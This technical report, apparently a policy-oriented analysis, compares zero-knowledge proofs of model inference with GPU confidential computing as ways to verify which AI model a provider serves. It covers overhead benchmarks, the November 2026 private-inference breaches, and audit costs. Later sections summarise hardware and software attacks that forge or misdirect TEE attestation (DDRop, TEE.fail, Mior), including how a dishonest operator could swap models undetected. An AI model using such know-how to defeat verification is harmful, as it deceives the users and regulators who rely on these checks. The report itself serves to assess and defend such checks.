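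Checking a reply on a single processor thread takes about 160 times as long as computing it on a GPU, which needs about 0.13 seconds for a 1,024-token request. But the checker needs neither the model's weights nor a server that can hold them. This matters most for closed models, which outsiders cannot rerun.

A proof is also a file that its owner can share. *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) mentions a developer who says a leading cybersecurity model has reviewed a software library. Users of the library currently have to take the developer's word. With a proof attached to the review, they could check which model wrote it.

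### What the 72-fold overhead compares

Anthropic compared FlashProve with vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, running Maverick on eight H100s. The proof took about 72 times as much GPU time as vLLM, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. Converting these ratios into a cost per reply requires knowing which tokens were counted for each system.

The proving rate counts every token in the window, prompt and output alike. A batch of 24 requests with 1,024 tokens each, divided by 221 seconds, gives 111 tokens a second, which matches the published figure. If each request has 900 prompt tokens and 124 output tokens, the prover proves only about 13 output tokens a second.

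The evidence strongly suggests that one FlashProve proof certifies all the output tokens in its 1,024-token window, although the rate alone does not show this. Anthropic presents such proofs as a way to show that a committed model produced "each response", and Razzaq writes that each request gets one proof covering its tokens. One prefill pass also yields the model's scores at every position, so certifying the whole reply requires no further passes. In principle, a proof could instead process all 1,024 tokens and certify only the last one, as zkGPT's does for its shorter window. A 500-token reply would then need 500 proofs, and the ratio would be 36,000 instead of 72.

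The figures imply that vLLM processed between 8,000 and 10,500 tokens per second on each GPU, almost certainly prefill tokens. At a ratio of 72, the 221 seconds of proving correspond to 3.1 seconds of GPU time, or 0.38 seconds on the eight-GPU server. Each decode step has to read at least the 17 billion active parameters, which take up 17 gigabytes in FP8, the 8-bit floating-point format that vLLM used. The server's memory can theoretically deliver about 27 terabytes a second, enough for about 600 steps in 0.38 seconds. That would be too few for replies of nearly a thousand tokens, even if all 24 requests used the same experts.

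vLLM could have reached the same average by decoding many more requests at once, since they would share each reading of the weights. But it would have needed nearly a thousand simultaneous requests and memory running at its theoretical limit. Prefill requires nothing unusual. At 8,000 tokens a second, it would use about 14% of the H100's peak speed for 8-bit arithmetic.

If the baseline is prefill, the range of 72 to 94 overstates the ratio for most real requests. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that decode takes three to five times as long per token as prefill, while proving takes the same time for both kinds of token. For output tokens alone, the ratio would be between 14 and 31. For a request with equal numbers of prompt and output tokens, and decode four times as slow, it would be between 29 and 38. If the baseline were decode instead, the ratio would be 72 to 94 for output tokens and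 three to five times higher for prompt tokens.

None of these figures comes near r = 1, the limit for opt-in use. Proving all the work of one busy eight-GPU server would take 576 more H100s at r = 72, or about 230 at r = 29. This limits one use Anthropic proposes, checking that AI companies comply with rules on the pace of development, because a regulator could ask for proofs of only a small sample of requests. With a 10% budget, a provider could prove about one request in 720 at r = 72, or one in 290 at r = 29.

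### What the prototype leaves out

FlashProve accepts at most 1,024 tokens per request, prompt and reply together. That is roughly 750 English words, too few for the security review of a software library. A longer window would probably raise the ratio as well as the total cost. In attention, each token gets a score for every earlier one, so 1,024 tokens involve about half a million scores per attention unit and 100,000 tokens about five billion. An ordinary server computes these scores on the GPU's fastest circuits, whereas the prover has to show that each step of the softmax was correct.

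Like DeepProve, FlashProve covers only greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the highest-scoring token. Sable already handles random sampling, so this limit looks easier to remove than the one on length.

Anthropic does not maintain the code, and Сизов reports that neither it nor any other lab has plans to deploy the system.

### Why a proof of integer arithmetic does not certify a floating-point service

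FlashProve proves a version of Maverick that has 4-bit weights and calculates in integers. Commercial services mostly run models in floating point, which stores each number as a limited number of digits and an exponent. The integer version's results are close to the floating-point results, but a proof requires an exact match.

Floating-point sums depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it gets 100.4, which rounds to 100, and the second 0.4 is lost in the same way. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. Integer sums are the same in any order, and an integer model rounds only where its specification requires.

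Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes how hosted models can answer the same question differently, even with greedy decoding, because the order in which a GPU adds numbers varies. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found that different types of GPU also disagree when the model, prompt and software are identical. A floating-point service therefore has no single correct output that a proof could certify.

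Suppose an honest provider serves a reply in floating point and is later asked to prove it. The prover runs the text through the integer model, and if that model would have chosen a different token at even one position, the provider cannot make a valid proof that it produced the reply. Such disagreements are common. If positions were independent, a 100-token reply would match throughout less than once in a million times at the 86.3% agreement that Solberg measured for Sable. Even at 99.9% agreement, only 37% of 1,000-token replies would match.

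Even if the provider proves only a sample of requests, it has to serve all of them in a form that it can prove, because it must not know in advance which ones the checker will draw.

The provider could serve the integer model to everyone. The proof would then certify exactly what users received, but the provider would have to accept any loss of quality and make its integer software as fast as its current system. In Solberg's figures, Sable's ratio roughly doubles when the baseline is an optimized 8-bit server instead of Sable's own integer server, so the integer server seems to need about twice as much GPU time as the optimized one. That would exceed the 10% limit for default use even if proving added no overhead. Better software could probably close much of the gap, because an H100 multiplies 8-bit integers as fast as 8-bit floating-point numbers.

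A provider could also keep serving in floating point and prove a weaker statement, for example that every token in the reply scored close to the top in the integer model. Honest replies would then pass, but so might replies from a slightly compressed copy of the model, which is one of the most tempting substitutions for a provider. Someone would also have to choose the tolerance, and the proof would establish only that the reply passed a statistical test.

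A provider could also make floating-point arithmetic repeatable and prove it exactly. Special GPU routines can keep the results the same whatever the load on the server, but they reduce throughput by about 20%, which raises the cost of serving by 25%. The prover would also have to follow every rounding step in the specified order, and rounding is already the main burden in systems that round much less often.

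The mismatch also affects the published ratio. Anthropic divided the cost of proving the 4-bit integer model by the cost of serving an FP8 model, whose replies FlashProve cannot certify. This is the right comparison for a provider estimating how much its bill would rise from today's level, but the provider would also have to include the cost of any slowdown from switching to integer serving.

### What the Lean proofs establish

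Claude, Anthropic's model, did much of the work on FlashProve, from the code to the protocol paper. Constantin reports that the team wrote the main security guarantees in Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step of a mathematical proof, because Claude's choices can be hard to audit. According to 杨, human experts set six top-level security axioms, AI handled the long intermediate derivations, and Lean checked them. Lean code makes up 95.2% of the repository, nearly 400 megabytes.

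The theorems cover three properties of the protocol:

- Completeness means that the verifier accepts an honest proof, except with negligible probability.
- Soundness means that a prover has almost no chance of getting a false statement accepted.
- Zero-knowledge means that the proofs reveal nothing about the weights.

The repository includes two verifiers, a slow one written in Lean and a fast one written in C++ for everyday use. Lean guarantees that the slow verifier accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. Pogorelec writes that the two verifiers gave the same result on every test proof. This is reassuring, but the C++ version could still have a flaw that the tests missed, and an attacker would look for an unusual proof that exploits it. In a dispute, both sides could fall back on the Lean verifier.

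Anthropic does not promise that the protocol in the paper, the protocol in Lean and the running code are the same. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that the definitions describe what people intended. If the Lean description of Maverick left out a step of the real model, the theorem would still hold, but for a different model. Somebody therefore has to read the definitions and theorem statements by hand, which is far less work than checking 400 megabytes of derivations. The repository contains an interactive visualizer to help.

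No part of the prover has been formally verified. This puts the provider at more risk than users, because a sound verifier rejects false statements however the prover produced them. A faulty prover might fail on honest replies, or it might mask the weights badly and leak them, and the user's verifier would not detect the leak.

### Attestable's result from August 2026

Attestable, a start-up, announced a similar speed three months before FlashProve. It said it could prove Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model with 31 billion parameters, at 53 tokens per second on one H100. noze reports that the company launched with $20 million in seed funding and calls its results "alpha". Its system also uses an integer version of the model, but its window of 16,000 tokens is about 16 times as long as FlashProve's.

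Gemma 4 31B uses all its parameters for every token, so the two rates are closer than they look. Multiplying tokens per second by active parameters gives 1.6 trillion for Attestable and 1.9 trillion for FlashProve. Sable reaches 1.4 trillion on a different GPU. Three separate teams reached similar speeds, which suggests that FlashProve's result does not depend on a lucky design or a peculiarity of Maverick.

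Attestable's rate is weaker evidence than Anthropic's because outsiders can run FlashProve and measure its speed themselves. Readers also can't tell from the rate alone how many requests Attestable proved together, how large the proofs are, how long they take to check, or whether 53 tokens per second holds for a full window. The number of requests matters because batch size alone changes FlashProve's speed by a factor of six.

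Estimating the overhead ratio requires the further assumption that an H100 would serve Gemma 4 31B as efficiently per active parameter as vLLM served Maverick. It would then process 4,400 to 5,700 tokens a second, and Attestable's ratio would be about 80 to 110. The ratio could well be higher, since GPUs usually run models without experts more efficiently.

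## Confidential computing on NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs

Confidential computing, the industry's term for using a trusted execution environment (TEE), lets the provider keep its usual floating-point software. The provider doesn't need to build an integer model or compute a proof, because the hardware reports which software is running. In most well-tuned tests in 2026, confidential computing reduced a server's throughput by 1% to 8%, but with unsuitable software the loss sometimes exceeded a third.

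### From power-on to the first prompt

NVIDIA introduced the feature with its Hopper GPUs, the H100 and H200, and kept it in the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, explain that the GPU cannot provide a TEE alone. It needs a CPU that can run a confidential virtual machine, a self-contained software computer whose memory the CPU encrypts with a key that the host's own software never holds. Intel's version of this is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Starting such a machine takes five steps:

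1. The CPU hashes the virtual machine's software as it loads and keeps the hashes where later software cannot rewrite them. This is measured boot. The GPU, for its part, starts only firmware that carries NVIDIA's signature.
2. The virtual machine and the GPU check each other's certificates and agree on a shared secret, as *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes. From it they derive the keys that encrypt everything passing between them.
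3. Each processor signs a report. The GPU's report covers its identity, firmware and security mode, and the signing key goes back to a secret burned into the chip at the factory. The checker supplies a fresh random number for the report, so the provider cannot replay an old one.
4. The checker compares the reports with known-good values. Only then does the owner of the weights release the key that decrypts them. A deployment that loads the weights first and verifies later has already exposed them, warns mohakchugh, in *GPU Confidential Computing*.
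5. The client makes its own check before sending a prompt. The signed report should include a fingerprint of the server's public key, which shows that the encrypted connection ends inside the virtual machine and not on some other computer of the operator's.

According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the attestation handshake typically happens once, at startup, and adds no delay to individual requests.

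The weights are stored unencrypted in the GPU's own memory, where a firewall allows access only to authorized code. *CloakLM* (2026) points out that encrypting them there would slow every access. NVIDIA's threat model therefore excludes attackers who open the chip package.

Users also have to take much on trust, because most of the GPU's firmware is secret. Gu and colleagues had to infer how the H100 works by intercepting messages between NVIDIA's software and the chip. They could not even determine which of the chip's internal processors produces the attestation, because an NVIDIA talk names one and the company's patents name another.

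### What attestation proves about the model

The signed reports cover the software present at launch but not the weights, which the server loads afterwards as ordinary data. The server software has to account for the weights itself, usually by hashing the weights it has loaded and placing the hash in the attestation evidence, as *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes.

The hardware thus attests to the server's code, which in turn attests to the weights. If a provider writes a server that hashes the advertised model but loads a cheaper one, the hardware will still sign a correct measurement of that server. Detecting the fraud requires reading the source code that corresponds to the measurement. Attestation therefore works best when the server is open source, even if the weights remain secret.

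The client then needs to know which model the hash stands for. Anyone can hash an open model's public file, but a closed model's hash is meaningless until somebody connects it to a name or a test result. *Attestable Audit* proposes running audits of the model inside a TEE as well. The auditing program could, for example, measure how well the model resists prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that the model reads) and certify the scores together with the hash. A client who later sees the same hash in a server's attestation knows that the scores apply to the weights on that server, even though the weights stay secret.

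The server's code also determines everything it does after launch. Readers of that code have to confirm that it passes on the prompt unaltered, uses the requested settings, and doesn't send any requests to another model. Attestation doesn't protect against honest mistakes either. The Anthropic bug that put Thai and Chinese characters into English answers would have passed attestation, because the faulty program was the one the provider meant to run.

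Unlike a FlashProve proof, an attestation describes a machine rather than a single reply. To record individual replies, the server can create a key inside the virtual machine, include the key's fingerprint in the attestation, and use the key to sign each prompt and reply. A signature takes less than a millisecond and about a hundred bytes, a tiny fraction of what a FlashProve proof needs, but it can be trusted only if the hardware has kept the key secret.

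### Why the cost lies between the processors

The GPU is not allowed to read the virtual machine's private memory, so data passes between them through a shared staging area. The sender encrypts the data and the receiver decrypts it. On the H100, this path carries about 4 GB/s, according to mohakchugh, compared with 64 GB/s for the unencrypted link and 3,350 GB/s for the GPU's own memory.

Ordinary inference sends very little along this path, because the weights are already on the GPU. A 1,000-token prompt is about 4 kilobytes and transfers in a microsecond. An 8-billion-parameter model needs 16 trillion operations to process that prompt, which take 16 milliseconds at the H100's peak speed.

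The slowdown comes from how often the CPU hands work to the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Khan, Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that each handoff on a B200 took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 with the TEE on. vLLM made about 185 handoffs per decode step, which added 2.28 milliseconds to a step that otherwise took 4.51.

That delay is the same whether the step serves eight users or hundreds. Larger batches and larger models take longer per step, so the delay is a smaller share of the total. The provider can also record a sequence of operations as a CUDA graph, which the GPU replays on a single command. In a simplified test program, this cut the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times.

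Most benchmarks report lost throughput. A server that loses a share L of its throughput needs 1/(1 − L) times as much GPU time for the same work, so its overhead ratio is r = L/(1 − L). The limit for default use, r = 0.1, corresponds to a loss of 9.1%.

### Hopper, 2024 to 2026

Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, compared performance on single GPUs with the TEE on and off, and found a loss of less than 7% for most typical requests. On the H100, the loss was 6.85% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and too small to measure for one with 70 billion. The second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the larger model produced only 2.5 tokens a second, slow enough to make a fixed delay per token hard to detect. The GPU's memory could in theory deliver that model's 4-bit weights over a hundred times a second.

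The overhead of confidential computing rises steeply when the server keeps changing models. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of an H100 that served three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters but held only one at a time. Throughput was 45 to 70% higher without the TEE. Every swap sent between 16 and 27 gigabytes of weights through the encrypted path, which takes four to seven seconds at 4 gigabytes a second. A provider that dedicates each GPU to one model incurs this delay only at startup.

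Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) served one model at a time on Google's cloud, so swapping cannot explain the slowdowns they report in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. The slowdowns were 17.7% for Mistral 7B and 21.1% for Qwen3-30B, calculated as the lost speed divided by the speed with the TEE on, so they equal r. The Qwen model also reached its maximum throughput at 32 simultaneous requests instead of 40. They did not trace the cause of the slowdowns, but the 7% from 2024 no longer looks like a safe planning figure for Hopper.

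### Blackwell, and the losses that software recovered

Yin, who had worked on the 2024 benchmark, found larger losses on newer hardware in *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026). With the TEE on, a B300 multiplies matrices at 99.8% of its normal speed but loses 13 to 27% of its throughput when serving at full load. The encrypted path carries 10 to 12 gigabytes a second on the H200, the RTX PRO 6000 and the B300. A faster GPU finishes its calculations sooner but waits just as long for data, so a workload that lost about 10% on the RTX PRO 6000 lost about 26% on the B300.

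In that 26% case, small copies from the CPU to the GPU accounted for 1.545 of the 1.561 seconds lost. vLLM made six of them per decode step, and each took about 1,389 microseconds instead of 32.

A scheduling feature of vLLM added to the slowdown. It normally saves time by sending finished tokens back to the CPU while preparing the next step. Encrypted copies can't overlap with that preparation, so the feature only adds work. Turning it off takes one command-line flag. For Qwen3.6-27B, this raised throughput from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens a second and lowered r from 0.27 to 0.10. Throughput without a TEE was 4,522 tokens a second.

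Yin and Wang also wrote a 30-line patch that moves the waiting to a separate thread. With 512 simultaneous requests, it raised throughput from 5,026 to 5,518 tokens a second, compared with 6,020 without a TEE. By these figures, the patch closed about half of the gap and reached 92% of the throughput without a TEE, though they describe it as closing up to 92% of the gap.

Other fixes helped with large transfers. Providers often move the stored results of a paused conversation to ordinary memory and fetch them when the user returns. The TEE increased the wait for the first token after such a fetch from 405 to 935 milliseconds, and the scheduling flag cut it to 413. Loading GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, took 287 seconds with the default loader and 8.4 seconds with one that used several encrypted channels prepared in advance. A faster loader would presumably have narrowed the gap in the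 model-swapping study too.

The flag helped mixture-of-experts models less. One with 35 billion parameters lost 25% by default and 19% with the flag set, compared with the fastest run without a TEE. Most of the B300 figures come from single runs, so small differences between them mean little.

In the August study by Khan and colleagues, the loss depended heavily on the software. On one B200, the standard release of SGLang, another serving program, lost 34 to 39% with an 8-billion-parameter model. A patch similar to Yin and Wang's cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, the same as without a TEE. With full CUDA graphs and patches, the loss on one GPU was usually about 1%, although it reached 6.5% in one test with long prompts and replies. The standard releases of serving programs did not yet include the patch.

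With several GPUs, the TEE also has to encrypt traffic over NVLink, the direct connection between them. MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion parameters, lost about 1.5% on four B200s and 3% on eight when generating 2,048-token replies. With 256-token replies, the loss on eight GPUs was 14.4%. Prefill causes most of the NVLink traffic that the GPUs have to wait for, and this delay is a larger share of the total time when the reply is short.

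NVIDIA tested Qwen3.5-397B, which uses 17 billion of its 397 billion parameters per token, on a B300 server with patched software. Confidential computing reduced its speed by 1.0% to 7.5%. Speed averaged 97% of normal with 8,192-token prompts and 95% with 1,024-token prompts, so the advertised "98%" is closer to the results for longer prompts.

| Test | GPU | Model and conditions | Throughput lost | r |
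|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | H100 | Llama 3.1 8B, one request at a time | 6.85% | 0.07 |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | H100 | Three models, swapped in and out | 31–41% | 0.45–0.70 |
| Wang, Waqas and Smith | H100 | Qwen3-30B, steady load | 17.5% | 0.21 |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Qwen3.6-27B, default settings | 21.5% | 0.27 |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Qwen3.6-27B, flag set | 9.2% | 0.10 |
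| Khan and colleagues | B200 | Qwen3-8B, standard SGLang | 39% | 0.64 |
| Khan and colleagues | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, patched, long replies | 3% | 0.03 |
| Khan and colleagues | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, patched, short replies | 14.4% | 0.17 |
| NVIDIA | B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B, patched | 1.0–7.5% | 0.01–0.08 |

Every row passes the opt-in test of r ≤ 1. Passing the test for default use requires patched software and a suitable workload, but the model closest to frontier scale passed at every load NVIDIA tried.

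### Models that need many GPUs

NVIDIA's August release notes listed confidential computing on Blackwell for single GPUs only (NVIDIA, 2025). Hopper could protect eight GPUs together, but one customer had to take all eight. By mid-2026, Blackwell B200 and B300 servers could protect up to eight GPUs with encrypted NVLink. Eight B300s have about 2.3 terabytes of memory, enough for DeepSeek V4 Pro at 4 bits per parameter but not at 16.

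How the provider divides the model among the GPUs affects how much performance confidential computing loses, especially with long contexts. If the GPUs share the calculations of each attention layer, they have to exchange results in every layer. Khan and colleagues ran MiniMax-M2.7 this way, and its loss grew from 9.0% for 4,000-token prompts to 14.5% for 32,000-token ones. They ran Qwen3.5-397B with complete attention layers on each GPU and only the experts spread out, and its loss fell from 11.1% to 1.9% over the same range.

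Confidential computing is harder across several servers than within one. GPUs in different servers normally exchange data directly through their network cards, but Blackwell's confidential mode blocks this, so the data has to pass through both servers' CPUs and the slow encrypted path at each end. This affects models too large for one server and the common practice of running prefill on some servers and decode on others. Khan and colleagues did not measure how much this slows inference. In a 2025 study that mohakchugh cites, training iterations took eight times as long on average in a setup with four GPU TEEs. Training exchanges far more data than inference, so this figure does not apply directly to inference.

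These limits are consistent with the judgement in *AViD Workshop 2026* that current implementations are typically unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. Asad, of the B200 study, gave the workshop's talk on the problem. The largest model in the benchmarks above, Qwen3.5-397B, needs only about 0.4 terabytes at 8 bits per parameter. The judgement is too broad for models that fit on eight GPUs, which already run with modest overhead, but nobody has published comparable evidence for a model spread over several servers.

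Attestation is also weaker on multi-GPU systems. Yin and Wang found that a customer using B300s can verify each GPU, but not the program that sets up the connections between the GPUs or the routing tables that direct their traffic. The host's operator controls both.

### What Vera Rubin changes

NVIDIA's next generation extends the protected area from eight GPUs to a whole rack. The Vera Rubin NVL72 connects 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs through NVLink, and VentureBeat calls it the first rack-scale platform with confidential computing across the GPUs, CPUs and NVLink. NVIDIA announced it in January 2026 and promised availability from the second half of the year, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026). The server maker Supermicro had begun shipping the racks by 29 September, according to ServerNews' *Supermicro начала поставки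 NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 с CDU на 1,8 МВт* (2026). The same article gives each rack's memory as 20.7 terabytes, enough to hold six copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro even at 16 bits per parameter.

The rack therefore removes the memory limit for models of several terabytes, and most of their traffic can stay on NVLink. Its speed in confidential mode is less certain, because NVIDIA promises "near-native performance" but gives no measurements for Rubin. Blackwell gives some reason for caution, since its faster chips made the relative slowdown from confidential mode larger until programmers adapted the software. Attestation also becomes more complicated. The CC Summit (2026) programme for 23 June lists an NVIDIA talk on the challenge of attesting dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as one system.

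新浪网's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reports that on 21 October NVIDIA added Confidential Bare Metal, which lets frontier developers run models on dedicated servers in other companies' data centres. The developer operates the machines and checks the attestation itself, while the data centre's owner stays outside the trusted area and so can't access the model's weights. Customers could verify the developer only if it also gave them the attestation and let somebody they trust inspect the serving code.

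## Private inference services and their breaches of November 2026

Several companies already sell inference inside TEEs, usually as "private inference", and they report that the TEE barely slows inference down. Phala, which runs only this kind of inference, gave its production overhead as about 0.5 to 5% in its report for 2025, well within the 10% limit for default use. If computing overhead were the only obstacle, such services should be common by now.

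### Half a percent of the traffic

OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many competing providers, handles roughly 25 trillion tokens a day. Miller says TEE-based providers carry at most 0.5% of that, or 125 billion tokens. Phala alone received 40 to 75 billion a day from OpenRouter in the month to 11 November. In 2025, Phala had presented 1.34 billion tokens in one day as proof that the technology worked at scale, so its traffic had grown at least about thirtyfold.

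The 0.5% figure probably understates demand for private inference. Much of OpenRouter's traffic goes to closed models such as Claude, which independent TEE providers can't run because they don't have the weights. Companies with strict privacy needs may also avoid routers and buy directly from providers. Still, low overhead clearly hasn't been enough to make private inference routine.

### What went wrong at Phala and NEAR AI

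In 2026 the security company Dragos spent several months sending about two million prompts to AI services. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) explains that each prompt contained fake login details, so any attempt to use them would show that somebody had read the prompt. At least three providers showed signs of leaking customers' data, and none of them knew until Dragos told them.

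OpenRouter responded by removing three providers and stripping 125 endpoints of their "zero data retention" status, a promise not to routinely store prompts and replies. It is also checking whether providers forward requests to third parties, according to its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026).

OpenRouter did not name the three providers. Miller writes that they were apparently AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala, and that OpenRouter sent Phala no traffic after 11 November. Phala is the only TEE provider of the three. One in three is a high proportion given that TEE providers handle half a percent of the traffic, but three cases are too few to show that they are less secure than other providers.

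Phala's breached server was running in a developer bypass mode, so the TEE was not protecting the requests. The intruder also got into a monitoring dashboard outside the protected area. According to Miller, a properly used TEE should have stopped the attack. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had previously reported similar cases in which Phala's production traffic passed through software left in a development mode.

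Phala had already suffered a breach in June. Its *Security incident notice* (2026) describes a flaw in its cloud management interface that let an attacker modify some of the confidential virtual machines Phala hosted. The attacker may have read secrets stored on them.

NEAR AI, another private inference company, had its TEE switched on, but SGLang, the serving program inside it, had a vulnerability. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), an intruder used the vulnerability to run code on one inference server and reached other systems from there. On 8 November the intruder could have seen requests as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode. The intruder also downloaded account details for about 100 users and got access to 18 customers' AI agents, which ran outside the TEE.

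Miller traces the breach to two mistakes in NEAR AI's own set-up. The company had never set the password meant to protect SGLang's administrative functions, and a flaw in its proxy, the program that screens incoming requests, let an outsider reach those functions.

The hardware guarantee did not fail in either case. Phala wasn't using it on the breached server, and at NEAR AI the attestation correctly identified software that had a vulnerability. NEAR AI writes in its report that confidential computing protects data from the operator and the host, but not from a vulnerability in the software running inside the protected environment.

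Both companies lost control of private data, and such a breach could also undermine proof of which model ran. Someone who can run code inside a server can presumably alter its replies or load different weights, and a measurement taken at launch would not reveal the change. NEAR AI reports no altered replies.

### The continuing cost of checking the software

Somebody has to examine the attested software, and again after every change. The overhead ratio does not include this work, because it takes people's time rather than GPU time.

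An auditor reads source code, but the hardware measures the compiled program, so the auditor compiles the source and checks that the result matches the measured file bit for bit. This requires a reproducible build, in which the same source always produces the same file. The provider has to use a fixed version of every tool and library, and parts of the system may be outside its control. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that a request for reproducible firmware from Google Cloud was unsuccessful because Google builds its version with proprietary tools and nobody has taken on the work.

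Providers also need public logs of which software ran and when, so that an auditor can check in December what a server was running on a given day in November. Otherwise, a provider could run a tampered version for an afternoon and then restore the original.

Professional audits of this software are rare. Phala and NEAR AI both build on dstack, an open-source toolkit for running programs in TEEs. zkSecurity audited parts of dstack with two consultants between 26 May and 13 June 2025. Miller knows of no other professional audit of these companies' software, and of no private inference provider whose bug bounty (a standing offer to pay outsiders for reporting flaws) covers this software.

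Seven months after that audit, an outside researcher reported that dstack's software for checking attestations had left out a mandatory test, so it could have accepted evidence signed by an unauthorized source. Phala (2026) rated the flaw critical and made the test compulsory. The flaw was more serious than a leak of prompts for anyone using a TEE to prove which model ran, because the verifier could have accepted false evidence.

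Meta paid for an audit of the system that summarizes WhatsApp messages inside TEEs. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) lists 28 issues, eight of them severe enough that an attacker could have bypassed the system's privacy guarantees. Smaller providers that have never had such an audit probably have comparable undiscovered problems.

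Volunteers do much of the remaining work, with mixed results. teemoon, which makes an Android app for NEAR AI, has reviewed every software image that NEAR AI has released since July, dozens in all. It noted in August that SGLang's control functions required no password, and in September that only NEAR AI's proxy stood between those functions and the outside world. In its account of the incident, teemoon concedes that its audits "recorded the open door" but missed both steps of the attack: the flaw in the proxy and a control function that could run an intruder's code.

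The reviewers of Venice, a reseller of private inference, did worse. KTibow, a security researcher, found that Venice's end-to-end encryption left one important setting unprotected, so an insider at Venice could have read customers' answers. Volunteers had missed this in four reviews of the same code since March, including one by Miller.

These cases suggest that publishing the code is necessary but does little unless skilled people have a reason to read it and the provider acts on what they report. NEAR AI left the functions without a password for months after teemoon's warning became public. It now says it treats the inference software with the same rigour as the TEE.

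Nobody has published a full budget for this work, but if a provider spent $1 million a year on audits, bounties and the staff to handle them, the cost per token would depend heavily on its traffic. At the 40 to 75 billion tokens a day that OpenRouter was sending to Phala, the spending would add 4 to 7 cents per million tokens. If inference costs 50 cents per million tokens, that is an increase of 7 to 14%, more than the TEE's computing overhead and possibly enough to fail the test for default use. With a hundred times the traffic, the same budget would add about 0.1%. Small providers could get some of the same benefit by sharing one well-audited set of programs, as Phala and NEAR AI partly do with dstack.

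### Forged and misdirected attestations

Since 2025, researchers have also broken the hardware guarantee. Two attacks from that year, WireTap and Battering RAM, needed physical access and worked only on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. A third, TEE.fail, works on the DDR5 memory in current servers and defeats both Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. According to researchers quoted by SecurityWeek, TEE.fail also breaks NVIDIA's GPU attestation, because it relies on those CPU protections.

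In *DDRop*, disclosed in September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues forged the evidence that Intel's TDX gives to a remote customer, so that a virtual machine under the attacker's control passed attestation as though it ran trusted software. The parts for the attack device cost $159, and installing it takes a few minutes. Intel offers a stronger memory protection mode that blocks some of the attack's other effects, but not the forgery. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports the researchers' claim that this is the first attack of its type to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system. Earlier ones could only read data from it.

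Chip makers don't regard physical attacks as their responsibility. AMD wrote in its reply to TEE.fail, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), that it planned no mitigations because such attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel kept its earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope. NVIDIA's H100 white paper excludes "sophisticated physical attacks", as noze notes.

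That defence does not cover *Mior* (2026), an attack on SEV-SNP that needs only software. Whoever controls the host machine can use it to read and change the memory of a protected virtual machine or to forge valid attestation reports. AMD designed SEV-SNP to withstand this kind of attacker.

A customer can also receive genuine attestation evidence from a machine other than the one handling their data. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden studied the protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection. They tested seven ways of linking the two, and none stopped an attacker from showing the customer a legitimate server while diverting the customer's data to another. The protocol establishes what software a machine runs, but not where the machine is or who owns it. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026)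 lists Meta's WhatsApp system among those affected.

### When the operator is the suspect

How much the physical attacks matter depends on who might be cheating. A bank that rents confidential machines from a large cloud company mainly fears hackers and dishonest technicians, and guards and locked racks keep most of them away from the hardware. But when a customer suspects the provider of swapping models, the suspect may own the building. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier (2025) objects to the vendors' position, arguing that physical access is "exactly the threat model" that the technology is supposed to address.

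DDRop requires physical access to the server and control of its host software, and the server's operator already has both. The parts cost $159, about the price of renting an eight-GPU server for ten hours at $2 per GPU-hour. That is very little compared with what a dishonest provider could save by running a smaller model for months. The provider would still need people with the skill to carry out the attack, and any of them could report it. Attestation therefore makes cheating much harder than editing a configuration file, but a determined operator with its own data centre can probably still do it.

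The evidence is stronger when the company selling the inference doesn't own the hardware. A start-up that rents servers from a large cloud company has a motive to swap models but can't get to the racks, and the cloud company would gain little from the swap. To rely on this separation, the customer needs to know that the server really is in the cloud company's building, which standard attestation doesn't establish. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that Google Cloud's version contained no real endorsement by Google as the operator for either TDX or SEV-SNP. Developers have since released "Proof of Cloud", in which witnesses vouch for the link between a machine and an operator. This again requires trusting people, though people other than the provider.

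An AI developer that runs models in its own data centres has no such separation. A regulator who wanted to know which model the developer was serving would need physical inspections or another verification method alongside the attestation.

### What the large companies promise

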